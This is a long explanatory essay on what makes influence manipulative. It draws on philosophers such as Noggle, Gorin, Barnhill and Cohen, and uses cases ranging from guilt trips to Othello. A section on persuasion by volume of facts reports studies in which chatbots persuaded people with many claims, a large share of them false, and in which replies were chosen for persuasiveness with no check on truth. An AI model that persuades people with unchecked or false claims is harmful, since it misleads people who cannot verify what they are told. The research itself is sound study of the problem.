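# What makes influence manipulative: bypassed reasoning, trickery, pressure and self-serving aims

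## Influence, persuasion, coercion and the question of manipulation

Manipulating a person means changing what they believe, feel, want or do without either forcing them or honestly convincing them. The word usually implies criticism. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a book-length theory of manipulation, dates the word's first recorded English use in this sense to 1828 and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Medical ethicists took an early interest, because consent to treatment seems worth little if a doctor manipulated the patient into giving it. Similar worries have since arisen about advertising, election campaigns, websites and artificial intelligence. Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is.

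The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle substantially revised in March 2026, begins with a hypothetical case. Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X instead. His reasons have not persuaded her, and he is unwilling to use force. Noggle lists ten things Irving might try next. He might exaggerate the advantages of X and play down those of Y. He might make Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y, or nag her. He might make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, a tactic commonly called gaslighting. He might let her know that he will sulk or end the friendship if she does Y. Or he might play on her greatest fear about Y until she changes her mind.

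Any of these could reasonably count as manipulation, depending on the details. If Y is seriously immoral, for example, Irving may not be manipulating Tonya by making her feel guilty about wanting it. The list is puzzling because its items have so little in common. Exaggeration works best when Tonya doesn't notice it, but she can't be nagged without noticing. Noggle had already collected a similarly mixed set of cases in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), including the story that the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

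### The neighbouring kinds of influence

Influence, the broadest term in the field, is anything one party does that changes what another believes, feels, wants or does. It includes manipulation, persuasion and coercion, along with much that nobody would think to classify. The person someone is trying to influence is called the target.

Manipulation also takes two quite different forms. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, illustrates them with a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him down. He climbs a water tower and makes a scene, and the police talk him down and bring him back to the clinic, where the officer now has to admit him. Smith has manipulated the police by giving them a false belief about his state of mind, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. The officer believes nothing false,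 but Smith has left her no workable alternative to admitting him. Noggle calls this situational manipulation, which also includes gerrymandering and the wrecking amendments that legislators attach to bills they want to defeat. Most of the debate about what makes influence manipulative concerns the psychological kind.

Rational persuasion influences people by giving them reasons and evidence to assess. Irving tried it and failed. The possibility of failure is part of what distinguishes rational persuasion, since Tonya could consider his reasons and judge them inadequate.

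Coercion is influence by force, or by a threat that leaves the target no reasonable alternative. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, such as pushing or imprisoning someone, from volitional coercion, in which the victim still acts, as when a robber demands "your money or your life" and the victim hands over the money. A threat proposes to make the target worse off and an offer proposes to make them better off, so whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the starting point for the comparison. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate, imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what normally happens but a threat compared with what morality requires, and Nozick thought it a threat because the slave would prefer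 the moral starting point. Some philosophers hold that offers can coerce too. Joel Feinberg's example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. Irving's warning that he will end the friendship has the form of a threat, but in most versions of the story it is not coercion because Tonya could refuse and bear the loss.

Deception is deliberately causing a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, which adds that the deceiver must know or believe that the belief is false. The definition also requires success, so a lie that convinces nobody is still a lie but not deception. Deception does not require a false statement. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino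 has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she was on a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived him without saying anything false, so checking her words for accuracy would not reveal the deception.

The last of these terms, nudge, is newer. A nudge is a change in how someone presents options that steers a choice without removing any of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the idea and required that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid. *What Is a Nudge?* reports that, by their test, moving fruit to eye level qualifies and banning junk food does not. Nudges are the standard hard case for theories of manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate, though the two descriptions are equivalent.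 A surgeon who cites the survival rate in order to get a yes may therefore be manipulating the patient. Defenders point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man on his way to a job interview who deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. The reply shows that the surgeon's choice needs a defence of its own, but leaves open whether there is one.

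### How to test a definition

Irving has given up on rational persuasion and will not use coercion, so the quickest way to define manipulation is as any influence that is neither of these. Philosophers test a definition like this by asking whether its conditions are necessary and sufficient. A necessary condition must hold in every case, as oxygen is necessary for human life. A sufficient condition is enough by itself for the term to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives an example of a condition that is both. Cockneys are traditionally defined as all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells.

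Definitions of manipulation are usually tested with counterexamples. A case of manipulation that lacks the proposed feature shows that the feature is not necessary, and a case that has the feature but is not manipulation shows that it is not sufficient. Definition by elimination, which counts any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion as manipulation, fails because those conditions are not sufficient. A candidate who dresses smartly for a job interview is trying to make an impression. This is hardly rational persuasion, since a good suit is poor evidence of how someone will do the job, and it is plainly not coercion. Yet, as Cohen observes, most people would call it dressing appropriately. The claim that all manipulation is deceptive fails because deception is not necessary, since a child who nags for an ice cream is manipulative without concealing anything.

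One weakness of this method is that it treats the investigator's intuitions about what counts as manipulation as data. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, ask whose intuitions these are, given that the philosophers consulting them come overwhelmingly from rich Western countries. Surveys could widen the sample, although it is unclear how far lay answers would settle the matter if manipulation is a technical notion. Borderline cases are a smaller problem, just as geologists can study mountains without an exact boundary between hills and mountains. A counterexample needs only a clear case, and several of the best-known ones in this literature are clear enough.

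### The continuum of pressure

A more informative proposal still places manipulation between persuasion and coercion, but ranks the three by how much pressure they exert. Rational persuasion exerts none, coercion exerts the most, and manipulation falls in between. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in their 1986 history of informed consent. In their example, a patient does not believe that a drug is the best course, but the doctor has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient agrees to take it, feeling intimidated and hoping for a better relationship with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so. Feinberg likewise placed manipulation on a spectrum of force from outright compulsion down to simple requests.

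The model fits sulking and nagging well, but it leaves out many other tactics. For example, someone might list options for a friend and mention a favourite first, knowing that the order affects what people choose. Cohen counts this as manipulation, though it involves no pressure. The model also leaves out exaggeration, Irving's most ordinary trick, because Tonya faces no penalty for refusing him. He has only misled her about what refusing involves.

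Cohen also argues that the ordering is wrong even where pressure is present. In one of his examples, a gang member stops a man in an alley and threatens to beat him up unless he hands over his shoes. In another version, a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers him a million dollars for them. The man may find the offer harder to resist than the threat, yet the threat is coercive and the offer, according to Cohen, is manipulative. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a defender of the continuum can say that pressure means how much worse off refusing would leave someone, and a man who turns down the million is no worse off than before the offer. One might also doubt that the offer is manipulative, since Cohen grants that the man's consent to it would be valid.

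No such reply is available for the reordered list, and it is also unclear where manipulation ends and coercion begins. Some writers say that manipulation becomes coercion when the target can no longer resist, others when responsibility for the act passes to the influencer, and these two points may not coincide. Depending on the couple, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you" may be a frank reminder of what is at stake, an attempt to apply pressure or an act of intimidation. Pressure therefore cannot be what distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence. It may still be one way of manipulating, which is all that most of the philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry associates with the pressure account claimed.

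### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Noggle's entry separates two questions that are easy to confuse: which influences are manipulative (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question).

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is wrongful homicide, although doing so would answer both questions at once. Allen Wood objects that moral argument ought to point to facts about a situation that give a reason to condemn it. If manipulation is wrongful influence by definition, a critic who says that a social media feed is wrong because it manipulates people has explained very little. Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security. People might well admire that, which would be strange if manipulation were wrong by definition.

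Even if manipulation is not wrong by definition, it might still always be wrong, whatever the consequences. Noggle tests this by changing the story so that Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in the city, and Irving is the interrogator who needs to know where it is. Hardly anyone thinks he must let it explode rather than play on her emotions. A more moderate view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. On this view, Irving is right to manipulate Tonya, but if he has an equally harmless and more honest way to get the location from her, he should use it.

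A different view holds that manipulation is *prima facie* wrong, meaning that it is presumed to be wrong but circumstances can remove the objection altogether. A footballer who feints to the left misdirects an opponent, but it would be odd to call the feint a small wrong that the goal made up for. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation is not wrong at all and that, where it is wrong, other considerations may still outweigh the wrong.

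Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong, and counts much ordinary behaviour as manipulation, such as telling a small daughter that dressing quickly will show she is a grown-up now. The definition plainly affects the moral judgement here, because the more innocent conduct a definition includes, the harder it is to say that manipulation is even usually wrong. Conversely, someone who defined manipulation as all influence except persuasion and coercion, and condemned all of it absolutely, would have to condemn wearing a smart suit to an interview.

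### Four proposed features

Four features recur in proposed answers to the identification question. An influence may bypass the target's reasoning, changing what they think or do without engaging their ability to weigh reasons, or by impairing that ability. It may trick the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a misplaced emotion or misdirected attention, often by hiding something. It may put pressure on the target, penalizing refusal or making it unpleasant without going as far as coercion. And it may serve the influencer's interests at the target's expense.

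Bypassed reasoning, trickery and pressure began as rival accounts of what manipulation is, and Noggle's entry still sorts most of the literature under them. The idea of self-serving aims comes instead from definitions that mention the target's interests alongside something else. Anne Barnhill, for example, defines manipulation as influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal, and adds that it typically does so in ways "not in her self-interest". *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) similarly defines manipulation by AI as influence designed to bypass a person's reasoning and to create an "asymmetry of outcomes" between whoever is using the system and the person it targets.

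Researchers who study AI systems must define manipulation before they can measure it, and their definitions emphasize different features. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately circumventing or degrading the target's capacity to reason, and treats deception as a special case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers dispute how to tell it from legitimate influence. The difference affects what an evaluator would count as manipulation. Tonya fully understands what Irving is doing when he nags her, so his nagging is not manipulation under the safety report's definition.

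Philosophers have not settled whether the four features together define manipulation. Some accept any one of several features as enough, others look for something that unites them, and Cohen doubts that any definition will work. The view that manipulation bypasses reasoning has the most support, according to Cohen, and many of the other proposals grew out of dissatisfaction with it.

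## Bypassing the target's reasoning

"Bypassing reason" can mean that the target doesn't deliberate at all, that they deliberate but something other than a reason affects the outcome, or that they deliberate worse than they otherwise would. The strictest reading excludes most everyday manipulation, while looser ones include a lot of innocent behaviour.

### Influence without deliberation

Subliminal advertising, as people imagine it, is the standard example of the strict reading. The words "Drink Coke" flash by too fast to notice, and viewers buy a Coke without having considered whether they want one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation notes that subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning almost certainly work far less well than people suppose. If they did work that well, hardly anyone would hesitate to call them manipulation. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators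 Always Threaten Rationality?*, borrows a more thorough hypothetical case from Alfred Mele. A dean who wants an academic called Beth to be more productive hires psychologists to brainwash her into new values, and her own reasoning plays no part in the change.

The philosopher Eric Cave described a less exotic version. He distinguished a person's concerns, the things they consciously favour, from motives that work outside their awareness, and he called influence that engages these unconscious motives "motive manipulation". In an example that Gorin adapts from him, a man has grudgingly agreed to see a play with a friend. On the way, he triggers the friend's unconscious compulsion to check the stove, and the friend turns back for home. Cave did not claim that all manipulation works this way.

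The strict reading, on which manipulation must bypass the target's reasoning, is too narrow as a definition. None of Irving's ten tactics would count, because Tonya thinks about the guilt, the sulking and the exaggerated advantages before she gives in. Gorin makes the same point with a presidential candidate named Jones, a religious sceptic who quotes Scripture at his rallies to win over religious conservatives. They infer that he is like them and vote for him. Jones has plausibly manipulated these voters, but he has not bypassed their reasoning, because his plan depends on their drawing that inference.

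### Non-rational influences on a decision

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On one reading, the target still deliberates, but the influencer introduces something into the deliberation that is not a reason. This reading covers the guilt trip and the fear that Irving stokes in Tonya.

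It also covers too much. A smoker who already knows that smoking causes cancer learns nothing from a photograph of a diseased lung on the packet, but the photograph may frighten her into quitting, and few people would say the health ministry had manipulated her. A parent who asks a child "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" appeals to feeling at least as much as to fact. The smart suit at the job interview, which was a counterexample to the definition by elimination, is a problem here too.

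Trust is a harder case. A traveller who asks a local the way to the station and follows her directions takes her word for it, without weighing any evidence about the streets. People acquire much of what they know in this way. If influence were manipulative whenever it didn't give people evidence to examine for themselves, most teachers and doctors would be manipulators. The traveller does seem to have a reason to trust the local, since locals usually know where the station is and seldom lie about it. But this means that trusting someone is rational only where the source is reliable enough to deserve it.

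A similar reply might work for the photograph. Smoking is dangerous, so fear is a fitting response to it, and a broad enough notion of reason could include fitting emotions. But a defender of Raz's view would then have to say which emotional appeals engage reason, which is very close to the question the definition was supposed to answer. A broad definition also raises a practical problem. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) warns that a concept covering too many kinds of influence could overburden designers of AI systems with requirements.

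### Making deliberation worse

Several philosophers therefore look at how influence affects the target's deliberation. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that affect deliberation for the worse. The cigarette packet does not fit this description, because it leaves the smoker with a better understanding of a danger she had been ignoring. In a case of Gorin's that does fit, officials want a law that will increase their power, so they spread alarm through a compliant press before presenting the bill as a security measure. Frightened citizens give too much weight to safety, and the bill passes with little opposition.

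Massimo Renzo defines manipulation more exactly, as intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons in order to make them fall short. The person may fail to do what they have reason to do, or may do it for the wrong reason. He denies that this bypasses anything, since the manipulator exploits the target's ability to reason and needs it to work.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, which suits borderline cases, but the result depends on how much reflection counts as sufficient. In an example Klenk takes from Sunstein's work, a passenger yells to warn the driver of an accident. The yell engages almost no reflection, but the passenger does nothing wrong, because there is no time for more. A salesman who creates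 the same urgency about a sofa does act wrongly, because the buyer has time to think. The test gives sensible answers in both cases, but only if we already have a view about how much reflection each situation calls for.

Hanna's and Renzo's definitions need a similar supplement, because people can have reasons in more than one sense. Jones's voters want a president who shares their faith and believe that he does, so voting for him is sensible given their belief, though it is a mistake given the facts. To claim that Jones made their deliberation worse, a critic has to judge it by the facts. By that standard, a campaigner who passes on a false report in good faith also makes deliberation worse. Jones differs from the campaigner in that he knows what he is doing, which is presumably why both definitions require intention.

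### The surgeon's choice of words

A good test for all of these readings is an example from the debate over nudges, in which a surgeon tells a patient that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die. If the patient's agreement depends on which wording the surgeon chooses, it isn't determined by the facts, as it should be. Psychologists call the influence of such wording a framing effect.

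On the strict reading, this is not manipulation, because the patient considers the operation and makes up her mind. On the reading based on non-rational influence, it is manipulation, but it would be whichever figure the surgeon chose. Even if the surgeon gives both figures, one has to come first, and the order could also influence the patient.

If the test is whether the patient deliberates worse, the result depends on what her deliberation is compared with. Suppose she wants above all to live longer and the operation is her best chance. Hearing the death rate might scare her out of a decision she has good reason to make, while hearing the survival rate would make that decision easier. On Hanna's definition, a surgeon who says "90% survive" has then not manipulated her, because she deliberates no worse than she would have otherwise. On Renzo's, the surgeon may still have manipulated her,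 because she does the right thing partly on account of the phrasing, which is no reason to have an operation. On either view, a surgeon who quotes the survival rate out of habit manipulates nobody, although the words have the same effect.

Gorin describes two doctors who exploit the framing effect for different ends. Dr Rasmussin's patient, Ms Jackson, is ninety and wants any treatment that might improve her health or extend her life. He has privately decided not to give her a costly treatment that he considers futile. To avoid a quarrel, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, and she decides that it is too risky. Her choice goes against everything she has said she wants, so the framing has plainly made her deliberation worse. The second doctor's patient is severely depressed and cannot bring herself to make a decision that her own considered judgement supports. He frames the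 options so that she can make it, which her illness had kept her from doing by reasoning alone. Gorin counts this as manipulation too, though he sees nothing wrong with it. On Hanna's definition it would not be manipulation. The disagreement is partly verbal, since both can approve of what the doctor did.

There is still no agreement on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Nudges that only inform people seem safest, but even a nutrition label may steer shoppers towards thinking about health rather than taste, because somebody chose what to print on it. Some philosophers accept that certain nudges are manipulative but argue that they can still be justified. The surgeon can usually avoid the problem by giving both figures and explaining that they mean the same thing. If she withholds one because it might change the patient's mind, she is no longer letting the patient decide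 based on the facts.

### Manipulating people with good reasons

In the cases so far, something was wrong with the target's reasoning or information. Gorin argues that manipulation does not require this. In one of his cases, Jacques has concluded after long reflection that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. He believes in God, so he is content to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, looks up the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him, without lying or exploiting any bias. Jacques thinks the arguments over calmly, accepts them and kills himself.

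The Jacques case is open to the objection that he reasoned badly, because the absence of God is not a good reason for suicide. Gorin therefore offers a case in which the reasons are good from any point of view. A man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure she will believe it, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie. His advice was excellent, but if she later read his diary, she could fairly say that he had been manipulating her all along.

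The diary would certainly upset her, but it is less clear what it proves. She might say that the scheme was manipulative because it hid his purpose, but that the advice itself was good. In that case the fault lies in the concealment, not in how she reasoned. James's case is harder to explain this way because nothing in the story requires him to hide his motive, though one can call him wicked without calling him manipulative.

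Gorin argues that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, so they will use a good reason when it is more effective than a bad one. In later work he defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and added that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. This definition shifts the test from the target's reasoning to how the influencer chose what to say.

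### Autonomy and Buss's objection

Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run their life by their own judgement. They argue that people govern themselves by deliberating, so anyone who interferes with their deliberation takes some control over their lives away from them. This would explain why manipulation can be objectionable even when it does no harm. Dr Rasmussin may have spared Ms Jackson a pointless treatment, but he also made a decision that she believed was hers.

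Some manipulation seems to support autonomy, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case in which Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. It still seems that he should have used an honest method if he had one, which is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy. A defender of that view can reply that Irving did nothing wrong, or that he reduced Tonya's autonomy for an evening to protect it over the following years. The second reply fits the case better, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks it wrong to override a person's autonomy even to protect that person's later autonomy.

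The philosopher Sarah Buss objects more generally that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her first reason is that manipulators do not take away their targets' ability to choose and usually depend on it, as Jones depends on his voters. Her second is that an autonomous person would not want to be free of all manipulation, because much of it is benign and some of it is valuable. Her main example is romance, in which people work to seem attractive and to keep one another guessing.

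Defenders can reply to both points. Autonomy might include being able to achieve one's aims as well as choose them, and someone acting on false information is less able to achieve them. Ms Jackson made a choice but did not get what she wanted from it. Defenders can also say that the manipulation an autonomous person would welcome in romance is not the wrongful kind.

The first reply is convincing for Ms Jackson and for Jones's voters. It is less convincing for the surgeon whose patient ends up with the operation that suits her aims, and not convincing at all for the woman who received two months of good advice. Autonomy best explains why manipulation is wrong in cases that fit the strict reading, such as Beth's brainwashing, where the victim has no say.

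### Persuasion by volume of facts

Experiments have found that AI systems change people's political opinions most effectively by giving them facts, which makes the question of what engages reason more pressing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models, the systems behind chatbots, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group.

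The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

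The models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation and got nearly 30% of them wrong.

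The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that more inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive, after allowing for the total number of claims. One model was also no more persuasive when they told it to make up information. That second test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

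*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) found a similar pattern around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The models argued for one of the two leading candidates, mostly with facts and evidence. A commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success out of 27 strategies, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. That is a correlation, but *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle) describes a more direct test, in which a model became substantially less persuasive when the researchers told it to use no facts. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. According to Nature Asia (2025), inaccuracies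 appeared even when the researchers had told the models to be truthful, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI's persuasiveness depends heavily on how fast it produces text. The researchers compared AI with several groups of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the debaters, who had meanwhile practised against it, disappeared. In a separate experiment, an AI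 that described what donations achieve raised the average gift from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

These results don't show whether the participants were reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations for why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, as evidence should. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Debaters who had practised against the AI were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, although they made fewer than five claims per conversation, judging by the increase the researchers report, and the AI made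 12.

Long, rapid replies leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner. If the AI had merely overwhelmed people, its effect should therefore have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect, which counts slightly against the idea that it simply overwhelmed people, but so little of either effect remained that the comparison is rough.

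There is stronger evidence that people could not check what they were told. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes rational persuasion as succeeding only when the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny, and many of these claims can hardly have received any. The participants were not necessarily unreasonable. Like the traveller asking for directions, they took someone's word for it, which is sensible if the source is reliable. But GPT-4o got more than a third of its claims wrong even when told to use facts, so it did not deserve that trust.

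On the strict reading, a flood of factual claims does not bypass reason. On Raz's reading it probably does not either, because the AI at least presents its claims as reasons. The flood can still make deliberation worse by supplying falsehoods faster than anyone can examine them. One of the training methods in the 2025 study comes close to what Gorin had in mind. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind the most. No step in this procedure checked whether the reply was true or gave the participant a good reason. When the researchers applied it to openly available models, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

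## Tricking the target into a faulty belief or emotion

A manipulator can rely on the target's good reasoning. The voters who took Jones's Scripture quotations as a sign of faith reasoned sensibly, but their conclusion was false. Many philosophers therefore see manipulation as a kind of trickery and look for the fault in the target's resulting state of mind. Deception is the simplest kind, since it leaves the target with a false belief, but these philosophers disagree about which other faulty states of mind a person can be tricked into.

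### Deceptive influence and disguised reasons

Noggle explains that the political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), defined manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the "putative will" of the people subject to it. Their putative will is what they would have decided without the interference. Jones meets both conditions if some of his voters would otherwise have backed someone else.

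Noggle doubts that deception is necessary for manipulation, and cites the Daisy advertisement that Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran against Barry Goldwater in 1964. A small child counts flowers, a nuclear bomb explodes, and a voiceover hints that Goldwater would start a war. Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in this appeal to fear, though people often treat the advertisement as a model of political manipulation. Goodin could reply that the hint was misleading unless Goldwater really was likely to start a war. His other condition is harder to defend, because critics often call films manipulative, as Barnhill points out in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, and a film that makes its audience cry need not change what they were going to do.

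Vance Kasten proposed in 1980 that manipulation misleads people so that what they do differs in kind from what they intend to do. For example, a woman who thinks she is paying for a friend's medicine may be paying off his gambling debts. Kasten's own examples also included cases in which someone made people feel guilty without cause.

Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", knowing that they are bad. Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents alongside Mills's view, forbid appeals to reasons that the persuader does not accept or emotions that the persuader does not share. These conditions would rule out what Jones does, but they are strict. They would also forbid an atheist doctor from telling a worried believer that her church permits an operation, because he doesn't accept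 that reason himself, though there is nothing underhand about telling her. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, later proposed that influence is free of manipulation when it meets two conditions, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty.

Mills's definition also misses influences that offer no reason at all. In one of Barnhill's examples, people selling a house bake cookies before a viewing because the smell makes buyers more inclined to bid. Barnhill counts this as manipulation because a delicious smell is a poor motive for buying a house. She does not object to a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window, since the smell is an acceptable motive for buying a cookie.

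### Norms for beliefs, attention, desires and emotions

*Manipulative Actions* covers such cases by counting more kinds of fault. Noggle argued there that beliefs, desires and emotions all have norms, and that a person acts manipulatively by trying to make someone fall short of them. He compared these states to levers that a manipulator tries to move away from their proper settings. The house buyers may have no false beliefs, but they want the house partly because of a temporary smell.

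The norm for beliefs is that they should be true, so Noggle counts every lie as manipulation, although Barnhill thinks simply lying to someone is different from manipulating them. The norm for attention is that people should attend to the beliefs that are true and relevant to their situation, and only to those. A manipulator can make them violate this norm by raising red herrings or leaving out something important.

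Desires should match what a person believes they have most reason to do. In Noggle's example, Satan tempts Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Both reminders are true. If the temptation worked, the fault would be that Christ most wanted to do something he believed he should not do.

Emotions should rest on true beliefs, and they should also be of the right kind. If Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul, Peter has reason to be sad. Paul, who dislikes Mary, would be manipulating Peter if he tried to make him angry with her. Emotions also direct attention, as fear directs it to an approaching tornado, so they should not make anything seem more important than it is. Jack violates this norm when he and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays and he reminds her that she might lose her job,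 hoping she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her anxiety may be entirely reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

### Othello, gaslighting and guilt trips

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful with Cassio, and Othello murders her. Iago creates this false belief largely by directing Othello's attention. His hints lead Othello to see evidence in things he would normally ignore, such as a mislaid handkerchief that turns up in Cassio's possession. Othello's jealousy is misplaced because Desdemona hasn't betrayed him. Iago lies outright when he claims to have seen Cassio wipe his beard with the handkerchief, although Noggle says he succeeds without doing so. By then, however, Othello is already demanding proof.

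Gaslighting tricks the target into believing that her judgment is less reliable than it is. This can do more damage than an ordinary lie, because she needs that judgment to notice the trick.

A guilt trip makes the target feel guilty without cause, or guiltier than she should. Barnhill distinguishes it from honest reproach with two cases. In the first, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike spends the weekend telling her that this was wrong and that she should return the money, and she feels guilty and returns it. Mike uses repetition and guilt in both cases, but Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation, because there he makes Janice feel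 guilt that he himself considers excessive.

This account helps decide which emotional appeals are legitimate, a question that the idea of bypassing reason left open. The photograph of a diseased lung is acceptable because smoking deserves fear. Noggle says the same of someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will take their suffering as seriously as it deserves. He even allows a psychologist to use conditioning if it brings a patient's desires into line with what the patient believes there is reason to do. On this account, influence is manipulative when the influencer is trying to move the target away from the norms rather than towards them, whatever the method.

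Barnhill agrees with most of this but thinks it covers too much. Suppose Mike secretly gives Janice ecstasy, which makes her so agreeable that she cancels her trip. Her emotions and deliberation fall well short of the norms, yet Barnhill would not call drugging someone manipulation. She therefore requires the influence to act directly on beliefs, desires or emotions, and admits that "directly" is imprecise.

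### Whose standard decides

Mike knows that Janice's guilt about Brazil is excessive. But suppose he believed that a daughter who frightens her parents should feel dreadful. Whether he manipulated her would then depend on whether we judge her guilt by his standard, her own or an objective one.

Noggle chose the influencer's standard partly because lying also depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who says what they believe to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. He also wanted a rule that people could follow. They may not know which emotion is objectively appropriate, or which one the target considers appropriate, but they know what they think themselves.

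Noggle accepted an awkward consequence of this choice. A politician who stirs up fear of people of another race without believing they are dangerous acts manipulatively, but a racist who sincerely believes it and stirs up the same fear does not. Noggle does not excuse the racist, and thinks he may be the worse of the two. But calling him manipulative would be like calling a man a liar for preaching that the earth is flat when he believes it.

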